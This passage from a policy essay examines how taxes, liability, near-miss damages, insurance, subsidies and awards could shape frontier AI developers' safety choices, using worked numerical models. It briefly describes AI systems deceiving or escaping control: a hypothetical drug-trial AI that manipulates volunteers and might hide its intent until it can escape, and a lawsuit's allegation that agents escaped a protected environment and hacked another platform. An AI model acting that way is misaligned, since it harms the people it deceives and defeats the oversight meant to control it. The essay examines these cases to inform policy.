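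An ordinary tax on profits could even lead a developer that wants prestige to invest more. Unlike the tax that Naudé and Dimitri propose, it normally lets a company deduct its costs. Suppose the losing team can use the deduction too, as a large company can if it has other profits to set it against. A 50 percent tax then halves both the winnings and the cost of research, so a team that wants only money doesn't change its plans. The team that also wants prestige gets half its research costs back and keeps all of its prestige, so its investment rises from 0.390 to 0.548, or to 0.5 if it has to break even.

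### The taxes that governments are considering

Most proposed AI taxes have little to do with safety. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options for American governments. Some would tax inputs, including data centers' electricity, computer equipment and cloud computing. Others would tax what a company earns or sells, including AI revenue and windfall profits. The stated aims include raising money, making data centers pay for the costs they impose on their neighbors, and discouraging layoffs.

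Virginia's lawmakers have approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use. A bill in Congress would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the money would pay for housing, infrastructure and care for children and the elderly as automation spreads. To the extent that a token tax falls on customers' use of a finished model, it works more like a tax on the prize than on research.

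Virginia's tax is closer to the kind the arithmetic supports, though it has a different purpose. Electricity is also easy to measure, because utilities already meter it. But meter readings don't show whether the power went to training a frontier model or running a search engine, which Faivre and Cen list as one of the main difficulties. They also expect a tax on electricity to encourage more efficient training. That would help neighbors' electricity bills, but it would also mean the tax slowed AI research by less than it reduced electricity use.

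Companies can also move their computing to places with lower taxes, and the model shows how much this could matter. Suppose the leading team wants to win and would invest 0.5, which keeps out a foreign rival that could afford at most 0.3. A domestic tax then doubles the leader's costs and lowers its investment limit to 0.2. The leader drops out, and the foreign team invests 0.3. Total research falls by 40 percent, but the team doing it is now beyond the reach of the government that imposed the tax.

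### Less research isn't the same as more safety

The teams in Naudé and Dimitri's model decide how much research to do, but not how much of it should go to safety, which makes the policy advice harder to interpret. Naudé and Dimitri recommend the tax because it lowers investment, but they also recommend a second prize for a useful but less powerful AI, which raises investment. The government could offer this prize through its purchasing. If the second prize is worth 0.25 and the team has at best a 40 percent chance of getting it, the team that wants to win invests 0.6 instead of 0.5.

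Naudé and Dimitri expect the additional investment to produce a better-quality AGI. That may be right if the government writes safety requirements into its contracts, as they suggest, but then the AGI would be safer because of the requirements, not because of the amount of research. How an industry divides its money also matters. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding that splitting an industry into more competing firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

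Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model that choice directly. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which improves the odds of avoiding a disaster. The winner gets a prize if there is no disaster. If there is one, every developer suffers a loss. Three numbers determine what a higher price for computing power does:

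- α (alpha) is how quickly safety improves as a developer spends more computing power on it;
- β (beta) is the same for performance;
- θ (theta) is how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves.

Jensen and colleagues find that when the developers are identical, more expensive computing power makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that θ has to exceed 1 for a tax to help, and a developer doubles its computing power for both performance and safety. If θ is 1.5, the odds of a safe outcome fall by 16 percent, because better performance creates danger faster than the extra safety work removes it. A developer that started with a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster now has an 88 percent chance, so a tax that makes developers buy less computing power helps. If θ is 0.5, the same doubling improves the odds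 by 19 percent, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises from 90 to 91 percent. A tax on computing power would then make a disaster more likely.

Jensen and colleagues had little evidence about which case matches reality. They thought a steep trade-off between safety and performance was probably more likely, but cited experiments from 2022 in which language models' helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as the models grew. Whether a chatbot avoids harmful answers is weak evidence about disasters caused by much more capable systems. Jensen and colleagues also checked their finding by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of numbers, which doesn't prove that it always holds.

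How the government spends the tax revenue may matter as much as the price. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) mentions earlier work on whether a tax on graphics chips should fund safety research. If more expensive chips make developers less safe, that research could offset some of the damage, provided developers used the results.

The model doesn't include prestige, but it is easy to add. Suppose being first brings prestige worth three times the money, and a disaster would destroy both. Winning is then worth four times as much as the money alone. The developer makes the same choices as one who wants only money but pays a quarter of the price for computing power and suffers a quarter of the loss in a disaster. A tax that quadrupled the price of computing power would cancel the effect on price but not the effect on loss. The developer would buy no more chips than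 one who wanted only money, but would still give disaster too little weight when deciding how to use them.

That second effect is likely to be harmful. *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, a blog post about the same model, shows safety rising steadily as both developers' losses from a disaster increase, whereas a prestige-seeker's losses decrease.

### Should a government help the most careful developer?

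A tax on every developer may not make AI safer. A government could instead make computing power cheaper for the developer it trusts most, but Jensen and colleagues find that this often has the wrong effect.

In one version of the model, both developers face the same risks, but one thinks safety is harder to achieve. When only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, subsidizing that developer is better than subsidizing the other, provided the two disagree strongly enough. If they disagree only somewhat, subsidizing that developer often makes a disaster more likely. The result for strong disagreement fails if the loser can cause a disaster too.

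In another version, the careful developer is the one that would lose more in a disaster. Subsidizing its less careful rival is then often better than subsidizing the careful developer. If the careful developer gets the subsidy, its rival cuts safety work to keep up, and the careful developer may not be able to make up for that with its own safety spending. If the less careful developer gets the subsidy, its lead lets it spend more on safety, and the careful developer won't cut safety work as much to catch up as its rival would have.

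The blog post likewise concludes that a government able to raise the tax on only one developer should usually choose the careful one. The post describes this result as surprising and tentatively attributes it to two assumptions, that a developer can cause a disaster even if it loses the race and that no developer ever drops out. The second assumption is questionable, because an expensive race can drive companies out. Taxing the most careful developer because of this result would be unwise, but the result does weaken the argument that helping the safest developer always reduces the danger.

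In the model, however, a very large subsidy to one developer pushes the chance of a safe outcome toward 100 percent, provided that the developer would lose something in a disaster. As its computing power becomes almost free, its rivals can no longer compete, so it can stop worrying about performance and spend heavily on safety.

But Jensen and colleagues add that this isn't strictly true if developers value an advanced AI for its own sake, even when nobody is competing with them. Curiosity is one such motive. A director who wants prestige may relax once nobody else can build an advanced AI first, but a curious one may use the free chips to find out what a still larger model can do.

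### When developers and regulators disagree about the risk

Overconfidence weakens liability and can also cause problems for taxes. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies a developer that is more optimistic about its product than the regulator is, when the regulator can't tell how optimistic the developer is.

The model has two periods. In the first, the developer can release its product to everyone or test it on a limited number of users. In the second, it can use the test results to decide whether to release the product widely or withdraw it. The public bears most of the harm, and the developer bears only a small part.

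A regulator could charge the developer for the harm after it happens, much as strict liability does. In the model, this works perfectly if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk. But an optimistic developer expects to pay too little, so it may release a product that the regulator expects to do more harm than good.

A Pigouvian tax that the regulator sets in advance from its own estimate can prevent such a release. Guerreiro and colleagues show that the tax isn't enough when the developer also decides how much to test.

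An optimistic developer expects the test to go well and open up a profitable market, so it wants to test on more people than the regulator thinks the danger justifies. A tax on each test user can reduce that number, but the right rate depends on how optimistic the developer is. The regulator can't rely on developers to report this truthfully, because the right rate is higher for optimists, which gives every developer a reason to understate its optimism. If the regulator sets one rate for all developers, some test on too many people and others on too few.

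Guerreiro and colleagues propose controlling the number of users directly. If the risk is uncertain enough, the regulator requires a test and limits how many people can take part. It then uses the results to decide whether to approve a full release or order the developer to withdraw the product. In the model, this achieves the best outcome without the regulator knowing anything about the developer's beliefs, because even the least optimistic developer wants to test on at least as many people as the limit allows. More than 50 financial regulators have done something similar since Britain's began in 2015, letting firms try new products on a limited number of customers.

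A tax could copy this policy only by taking all the revenue of a developer that didn't do what the regulator wanted. For a company that cares only about money, that amounts to a ban. A developer who wants prestige might release the product anyway and earn nothing from it. An order to withdraw the product doesn't depend on what the developer wants, although the government still has to enforce it.

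This solution has weaknesses. Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so a regulator that is too pessimistic will keep useful products off the market. Testing is also useful only if the developer can withdraw the product afterward. If it can't, Guerreiro and colleagues would have the regulator allow or forbid the release at the start. That would apply to a model whose files anyone can download, since the developer can't recall the copies. And the policy controls only the release of a product, so it would not cover a dangerous experiment inside a laboratory.

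Guerreiro and colleagues say that when they first presented the paper, many people found it implausible that a company would limit a release to learn about its dangers to society. In April 2026 Anthropic voluntarily did this with Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model. A restricted release gives up revenue but still lets a company announce what it has built. A developer who wants credit may therefore accept a limit on users more easily than one who wants income, but for the same reason the limit would do little to slow a race to announce first.

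## Do lawsuits and fines deter a developer who does not mainly care about money?

Liability applies after someone gets hurt, whereas a tax or a limit on users applies before, so liability changes a developer's behavior only through what the developer expects a court to do. Its main attraction for AI is that the government doesn't have to know how to make a model safe. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to work that out, and frontier developers know far more about their systems than regulators do.

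### What a court would ask

Under American law, a person injured by an AI system would usually have to prove negligence. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts judging negligence consider only some of the choices that create risk. If the driver of a large SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a big car or whether the trip was worth the danger. A court would probably treat an AI developer the same way, asking whether the company ran the usual tests but not whether it should have released the model at all. A company that did what its rivals do could escape liability even if its engineers knew that the usual safeguards were likely to fail.

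That is a serious gap for a developer who wants to be first, because the most dangerous choice may be to go ahead. Weil would close the gap by having courts apply strict liability to frontier AI, as they already do to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that judges rarely add new activities to this category. Judges also tend not to apply strict liability to the maker of a dangerous object after someone else has bought it.

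### Damages that nobody could collect

Liability has two limits that apply whatever the developer wants. One is that a company can't pay more than it has. The firm in Shavell's example risks a $100 million accident and ought to spend $3 million on moderate safety work. If it has only $50 million to lose, its expected cost is $7.5 million with no safety work, $8 million with a moderate amount and $10 million with a high amount, so it does none. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof, because the damages it can't pay don't deter it. Moderate work would make financial sense only if the firm had more than $60 million to lose.

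The other limit is that some disasters would leave no working court. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and a much smaller catastrophe could also shut down the legal system.

Damages would become too large to pay well before that point. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Filan notes that US regulators value a life at about $10 million, so a million deaths would come to $10 trillion. In November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit against Anthropic and its rivals.

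### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss, to cover that risk.

Suppose an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted the system to deceive anyone. A more cunning system might have behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control. The victims' lawsuit lets a court make the defendant pay for that larger risk before a disaster that could leave no court to hear the case or no defendant able to pay.

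In an example from Filan's interview, releasing a system carries a 0.01 percent risk of killing a million people and a 0.0001 percent risk of wiping out humanity. The expected loss is 100 lives from the first risk and about 8,000 from the second, or roughly $81 billion at $10 million a life. If the system also had a 50 percent chance of causing one near miss, the punitive damages in that case would have to be $162 billion for the developer's expected payment to equal the expected loss.

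Weil would assign more of the damages to accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. Otherwise, a developer could fix the small failures that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

The proposal depends on near misses being common, because each award has to be small enough to collect. Weil understands that insurance policies currently cover at most about $10 billion. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, awards of that size could cover a catastrophe that does $10 trillion in damage or kills a million people. With only ten, the awards could cover a catastrophe that kills 10,000 people. Covering human extinction would require near misses to be eight million times as likely as extinction, or 80,000 times if insurers could be persuaded to cover $1 trillion, the limit Weil's original paper assumed. Weil accepts that if near misses are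 rare, governments may need to approve AI systems in advance, as they do with new drugs.

The law would also have to change, because courts now award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the US Constitution limits how far those damages can exceed the victim's loss. Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen. That worries Weil less, since the amount a developer expects to pay would still be right if juries' overestimates and underestimates balanced out.

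For a developer who wants prestige, damages for a near miss have an advantage over damages for a completed disaster because they can come due during the race and leave less money for chips. But that requires fast courts, and Van der Merwe and colleagues say that a final judgment often comes several years, or even decades, after the claim. A director who expects to win the race in three years may not care much about damages due in ten years.

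### Could the companies pay?

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which frontier developers could survive a $20 billion judgment, which is about the most that any company can insure against. In mid-2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all have paid, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI, then valued at $300 billion, and Anthropic, at about $60 billion, might have raised the money if the accident that led to the judgment hadn't scared off their investors. xAI had Elon Musk's fortune behind it.

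The leading startups have since become much richer. OpenAI's valuation had reached $852 billion by May 2026. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in November 2026, and its first day of trading valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported. Musk's AI business is now part of SpaceX. A $20 billion judgment would probably not bankrupt any of these companies, although the accident that led to it could also make the company's share price collapse. But damages of $10 trillion for a million deaths would still be almost six times Anthropic's first-day valuation.

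Trout concludes that inability to pay isn't the main reason these companies take too little care. Trout suspects that Altman and Musk wouldn't act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion or even $80 billion in cash at all times in case of an accident. This is only an intuition, but what OpenAI's founders wrote to each other makes it hard to dismiss.

Trout argues that racing better explains why companies spend too little on safety. Competition makes companies fix frequent faults, such as made-up answers, because customers notice these, but preventing a rare catastrophe wins few customers. A startup that is quickly spending its investors' money is also more likely to fail by falling behind than by losing a lawsuit. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted more priority for safety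 research. The survey supports the claim that companies spend too little on safety, but it can't show that racing is the cause.

Trout also blames optimism and overconfidence, which are common among startup founders. In one of the paper's examples, an idealistic founder who doesn't mind losing money believes that the problem of aligning superhuman AI with human values is solved, and releases a superhuman system despite outsiders' warnings. No amount of damages would deter this founder.

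The usual model of a judgment-proof company assumes that the company cares only about the money it has now. Trout notes that this ignores future profits, the privileges a company loses in bankruptcy, and everything people value besides money. Bankruptcy is therefore worse for a director who wants to be first than the model implies, because it could end the project. Researchers in California have less to fear because the state doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. If their laboratory went bankrupt, they could continue much the same work at another company.

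Trout proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophes, ideally from a specialized insurer that the developers own together. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI, although the company didn't fund the paper. Trout's job is a reason to be wary of the proposal. It is less of a reason to doubt the finding that rich developers can pay, which surprised Trout and contradicts Trout's earlier work.

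### Deploying in spite of a shared disaster

A developer may release a dangerous system even if it would suffer in the disaster itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models two rivals that are both close to deploying AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost *I* and has a chance *p* that the system is safe, in which case it wins a prize worth *V*. If the system isn't safe, each side loses *D*. In a strict winner-take-all race the two sides can expect:

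- Leader: *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: −(1 − *p*)*D*

Suppose the chance of safety is 80 percent, the prize is worth 25, a disaster would cost each side 100, and deploying costs 10. The leader expects to lose 10 and the follower 20. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather deploy than let the other do it. A worse disaster doesn't change that preference. If it would cost each side 1,000, the leader expects to lose 190 and the follower 200, so leading is still better by 10.

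The paper calls this range of prizes the "suicide region". In the example with a disaster loss of 100, it runs from 12.5 to 37.5. If the prize is smaller, deploying isn't worth the risk even to beat a rival, and if it is larger, the leader expects to come out ahead. If both sides' losses are counted, deployment is worthwhile only when the prize exceeds 62.5.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that if one side waits, the other deploys an equally dangerous system. If waiting might persuade the rival to wait too, or to use the time for more tests, the size of the disaster would matter. The paper cites a RAND model of an earlier stage of the race, in which a large enough shared danger can make it stable for both sides to hold back.

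A penalty that only the leader pays also changes the comparison. The paper's double liability rule sets this penalty at twice the loss each side would suffer, or 200 here. The leader would suffer the same loss as the follower, so its own loss doesn't influence its choice, and the penalty has to account for both losses. The leader then expects to pay an extra 40 and deploys only if the prize is worth more than 62.5. Smaller penalties also help. With a prize of 25, any penalty above 50 would stop the leader from deploying.

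Since nobody could collect after a global disaster, the developer would have to hand over the money before deployment, for example to an independent custodian. It would lose this deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. The deposit can be smaller than the paper's formula suggests, because the formula assumes that the developer pays only if the system turns out to be unsafe. If the chance of that is one in five, the certain loss of a deposit of 40 deters the developer as much as a possible penalty of 200.

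The double liability rule stops working when the disaster is too large, because nobody can deposit twice the cost of global ruin. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* therefore recommends it mainly for severe accidents that society would survive. A leader may also decide that dominating its rivals is worth the deposit. Prestige can make the rule insufficient too. If being first with a safe system brought the leader prestige worth 75 on top of the prize of 25, the penalty would have to exceed 350 instead of 50.

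The model also implies that a limited AI disaster won't slow the race by itself, because both sides would learn only that the shared danger is greater than they thought. Weil's near-miss damages would change that, because they would take money from only one side.

### What a lawsuit costs besides money

Lawsuits also take time. Musk's case against OpenAI took about two years to reach trial. But the company's valuation nearly tripled between March 2025 and the trial, so the case doesn't seem to have held it back much. Van der Merwe and colleagues think the threat of drawn-out litigation can still strongly influence companies. The threat probably matters most at a small laboratory, where the people who answer the lawyers' questions also run the experiments.

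Each side in a lawsuit can also demand the other's documents, which is how Brockman's journal became public. The owner of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania sued the manufacturer after the 1979 accident there, and damning facts about both companies began to come out. Trout writes that they settled abruptly under pressure from other plant owners, who feared for the industry's reputation. A developer who wants prestige would hate this kind of exposure, especially if it helped rivals catch up. A researcher driven by curiosity has less reason to mind, because the work can continue.

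However, fear of exposure can make a company less safe. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that developers may avoid investigating or documenting their models' risks, in case the records help someone sue them later.

A public finding of fault might hurt a developer who wants prestige more than the damages would. But the parties settle the vast majority of viable claims before judgment, so courts rarely make such a finding. The finding would also have to reach people whose opinion the developer cares about. If other AI researchers admire the model, the developer may not care much about a jury's disapproval.

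A developer who does not mainly care about money may still find it hard to give up control. Musk stopped funding OpenAI when he couldn't get control of it. A lawsuit can threaten a developer's control because a company that can't pay a judgment may go into bankruptcy, where its creditors and a judge have a say in what it does next.

Making executives personally liable could deter those who don't care about the company's fines, but insurance may weaken this effect. Companies often buy liability insurance for their directors and officers, and Trout cites research finding that these insurers often do little to limit misconduct.

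Insurance can't cover the loss of a top job, which would matter to an executive who wanted prestige as well as to one who wanted money. After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, gives their operators report cards and relies mostly on peer pressure. The institute once got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator. This is only one case, and the leak was probably frightening because the regulator could revoke licenses.

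Nonprofit hospitals are a natural place to study how liability affects organizations without owners to enrich. American courts once largely protected them from negligence suits because they were charities, but most states ended that immunity in the decades after 1940. Hospitals could insure themselves against the new claims, and medicine was changing quickly at the same time, so we can't tell from the legal change alone whether the threat of lawsuits made them more careful. The change does set a precedent for making charities pay their victims.

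### Court orders and fines in 2026

Developers who want prestige or discovery would mind losing permission to continue their work, and several plaintiffs are asking courts to take that permission away. A court can issue such an order before a disaster happens, so the order doesn't depend on whether the developer could pay for the damage.

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT's users, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

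The judge had not ruled on the request by mid-November, so no order forced OpenAI to pause. The lawsuit may have influenced OpenAI, but the company had other reasons to be cautious. According to the complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a protected environment in July and hacked another company's platform, and OpenAI took days to notice.

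The nonprofits filed that complaint in San Francisco on November 12, 2026, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They want a court order to stop the companies from developing more advanced models, under California's law against unfair business practices. The complaint quotes the companies' leaders, including Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly."

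Stopping most of an industry would be a drastic step for one state court. But even a narrower order, such as one requiring outside approval before training, would affect a director who didn't care about damages. Covering five companies would also matter, because if a court stopped only OpenAI, its researchers could continue their work at Anthropic or Google. However, using executives' warnings against them could teach other executives to keep quiet about danger.

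Fines are small compared with the value of a leading AI company. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported. On the $13 billion in revenue that OpenAI projected for 2025, 3 percent would be $390 million, or about 0.05 percent of its valuation in May 2026. A developer who wants to be first might be willing to pay that, and some fines even increase the behavior they punish. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which is harder to treat as a business expense.

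California's penalties are smaller still. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, report that the state's 2025 frontier AI law, S.B. 53, caps them at $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, but they think California was right to emphasize reporting over liability.

### The lesson from cyber insurance

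In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that more liability would make AI much safer even if developers cared only about money, because developers would buy insurance against it. They base this on what happened in cybersecurity. In 2002 California began requiring companies to report thefts of personal data. Victims sued, and companies bought insurance to cover the lawsuits. By 2012 the US government hoped that insurers would make their customers improve security, much as fire insurers encourage people to install sprinklers.

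Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that cyber insurers helped customers limit their liability but did little to reduce the risk of attacks. Companies kept many attacks secret, so insurers had little data, and attackers kept changing their methods. Insurers relied on long questionnaires because proper inspections were expensive and might drive customers to a competitor. They then set most premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that spent more on security paid the same as one that didn't. Insurers also supplied lawyers who sometimes kept investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place, in case a plaintiff got hold of the information.

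The same thing could easily happen with AI. A premium based on revenue works much like a tax on revenue, so it wouldn't reward care or do much to slow a developer who wants prestige.

Cyber insurance may have done more good than this account suggests. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) standard across industry. Frontier AI also has only a few large developers, and Trout finds that insurers make much more effort with big commercial customers and with catastrophic risks, where they can't wait for data on past claims. For example, the nuclear industry's jointly owned insurer uses the institute's inspections when it sets premiums. But the industry created that insurer only after the accident at Three Mile Island, which happened while a different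 company was insuring plant operators against liability.

For now, many insurers are avoiding AI risks. State insurance commissioners have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). A company without this coverage risks more of its own money, but it has no insurer checking its work.

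Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have the government require audits, tests and reports of AI accidents from the start. They admit that regulators, like insurers, don't know which safeguards work best. But a regulator can order every company to report its accidents, a power the cyber insurers never had.

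## Can subsidies and prizes draw ambitious researchers into safety work?

Liability, fines and taxes make carelessness more expensive. A government can instead pay for care, which companies are less likely to fight. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, argues that American politicians who see AI as a race against China have little appetite for new rules but might vote for rewards. Arbel, a law professor, proposes several:

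- a tax credit for companies that do safety research;
- a credit of perhaps 10 percent for customers who buy a certified AI service;
- an "AI Safety Charter", whose members would get priority for government contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data;
- a presidential medal for about three organizations a year, and a public leaderboard of who solved which safety problem first.

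In *Racing to Safety* (2026), Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that AI laboratories spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe. They propose two tax credits, and would also take tax benefits back from unsafe developers and spend the money on public AI safety projects.

Leading developers already have plenty of money, but Arbel says the aim of a subsidy is to change where they spend the next dollar. In 1983 the Orphan Drug Act gave American drug companies, which were also rich, a tax credit for work on rare diseases, and hundreds of new drugs followed. The law also gave each drug seven years of exclusive sales, so the tax credit alone can't explain the result.

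A safety team may lack computing power even at a rich company. OpenAI promised one safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured, but Arbel reports that the team got only 1 to 2 percent. Grants of computing power would address that shortage directly.

A tax break may be too small to draw ambitious researchers into safety work. *Tax incentives for AI safety*, a short forum post whose author doubts the idea is promising, suggests letting companies deduct an extra 50 percent of safety researchers' salaries. At the American corporate tax rate of 21 percent, a company would save $105,000 on a salary of $1 million. A company with no taxable profit would save nothing that year, and OpenAI had not yet made a profit as of May 2026.

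A discount of about a tenth could sway a manager undecided between two projects. It would do little to persuade the director in the earlier example, who would give up $7 million to avoid seeing a rival announce first. To cover that as well as the $3 million cost of moderate safety work, the state would have to offer more than $10 million, twice the expected harm the work prevents.

### What business customers will pay for

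Some demand for safety exists without state help. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, a provider sells access to its model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give bad legal advice. The provider decides how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each agency over its fee. The agencies can add their own safety training.

In the basic model, only the agencies pay for accidents, but the provider can charge them more for a safer AI model. The same safety training helps every customer, so a provider with more customers has more reason to invest in it.

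But the provider gets only part of the benefit. Suppose an improvement costs $6 million and is worth $1 million to each of ten agencies. If bargaining gives the provider half of that value, it would collect only $5 million, so it doesn't make the improvement, although the agencies would gain by paying for it together. A subsidy of slightly more than $1 million would change the provider's decision. The agencies tend to invest more than would maximize the industry's total profit, because each wants an advantage over its rivals.

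Regulators can raise safety further with fines, subsidies or audits that enforce a minimum standard. To compare these in a simplified version of the model, suppose a company does *k* units of safety work at a cost of 1 each, and accidents cost it 100/*k*, either directly or through lower fees. With no policy, its total cost is lowest when it spends 10 on safety and loses 10 to accidents. The last column adds a case that the paper leaves out, in which the developer also loses prestige worth 1 for each unit of safety work because the work delays a release.

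| Policy | Safety work, profit only | Company's total cost, profit only | Safety work when delay also costs prestige |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 20.0 | 7.1 |
| Fines that double the cost of accidents | 14.1 | 28.3 | 10.0 |
| Subsidy for half the cost of safety work | 14.1 | 14.1 | 8.2 |
| Audit that requires 14.1 units | 14.1 | 21.2 | 14.1 |

For a company that wants only profit, subsidies, fines and audits all produce the same amount of safety work and differ only in who pays. The subsidy is much weaker when a company also wants prestige, because it covers half the financial cost of safety work but none of the lost prestige. It then raises safety work by about 15 percent instead of 41 percent. Fines still raise it by 41 percent, though from a lower starting point. The audit works equally well on both kinds of company, but the paper's model assumes perfect enforcement, and too strict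 a standard could drive a company out of the market.

The paper assumes that the provider and its customers all maximize profit. This is reasonable for travel agencies, so they would probably pay more for a safer model whatever its provider wanted. But whether the provider responds to higher fees or a subsidy by doing more safety work depends on its motives. A provider that wants to be first might accept lower fees to release earlier, unless it needed the income to break even.

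The model also leaves out catastrophes. Customers pay to avoid accidents that would cost them money, but most victims of a catastrophe would be strangers. Arbel holds up Volvo as an example to AI companies because it made three-point seat belts standard in 1959, let competitors use the design, and became famous for safety, but Volvo's customers were buying protection for themselves and their families. The proposed credit for buyers could partly make up for this if the certificate covered dangers that customers would otherwise ignore, such as an AI system that deceives its operators.

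### The price of a new research topic

A company can order its researchers to work on safety, but the best of them can easily find another job, so it matters how much persuasion they need. The most careful estimate of what it takes to get scientists to switch research topics comes from medicine.

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research and sometimes invites grant applications on a particular topic. Using data from 2002 to 2009, Myers compared the wording of these invitations with the abstracts of scientists' earlier papers to measure how far each scientist's past work was from the topic, as ACSH, a science advocacy group, explains. Myers then estimated how this distance and the money on offer affected who applied, allowing for scientists taking their competitors into account.

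Scientists mostly applied for work that resembled what they already did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) found that being in the top 1 percent for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. More money also attracted applicants, but it mattered much less. An early abstract, posted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution in 2018, estimated that getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", took four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

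At that price, $40 million would get 40 scientists to change their research topics slightly for one year. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, planned to spend about that much on technical AI safety research over five months in 2025.

The cost of moving an AI researcher could be quite different. Capability researchers can often use their existing skills in safety work. For example, someone who trains models to follow instructions can use the same skills to train them to refuse dangerous ones. Coefficient Giving says that many researchers have already switched and done useful work. But AI researchers are much more expensive to hire. The best-paid 1 percent in industry earned an average of $1.94 million in 2021, so $40 million would employ about 20 of them for a year. Researchers at frontier laboratories also have large computing budgets already, whereas a medical scientist may need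 a grant to do any research at all.

Funders can make it easier for researchers to move into safety work by choosing problems that suit their existing skills. Britain's Alignment Project pays established cryptographers, mostly to work on watermarks, backdoors and proofs that certain problems are hard to solve, according to the Canary Institute's *Industrializing a small field*. This attracts able people quickly, but the safety research that cryptographers are ready to do may not be the research the funder needs most.

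Scientists also have a good reason to stay in their own field. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a study in which papers did worse the further the scientists had moved from their previous work, even when the new subject was COVID-19. Younger and older scientists were affected equally, which suggests that the problem was learning a new field rather than lacking a reputation in it. Someone who wants prestige therefore risks losing it by moving. More grant money doesn't remove that risk, but a mentor in the new field might. Physics Today (2024) names such a mentor and funding as the two keys to a successful switch.

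Myers's results are partly encouraging for funders. The invitations attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the higher cost. The results also show that money does get scientists to change direction, though not by much.

### Recognition without money

A researcher who wants esteem might respond better to an award than to a grant. Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, tested how recognition affects new volunteers at the German-language Wikipedia. Each month for eleven months, Gallus removed vandals and advertisers from the list of newcomers and randomly chose 150 of the rest to receive an award called "Edelweiss with Star". Winners received a picture and a message on their Wikipedia page, plus a place on a public list. The award came with no money, and it could hardly help anyone's career because most contributors use pseudonyms.

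In the following month, 42 percent of the 1,617 winners were active, compared with 35 percent of the 2,390 newcomers who also qualified but weren't chosen. Winners were still more likely to be active in each of the next four quarters.

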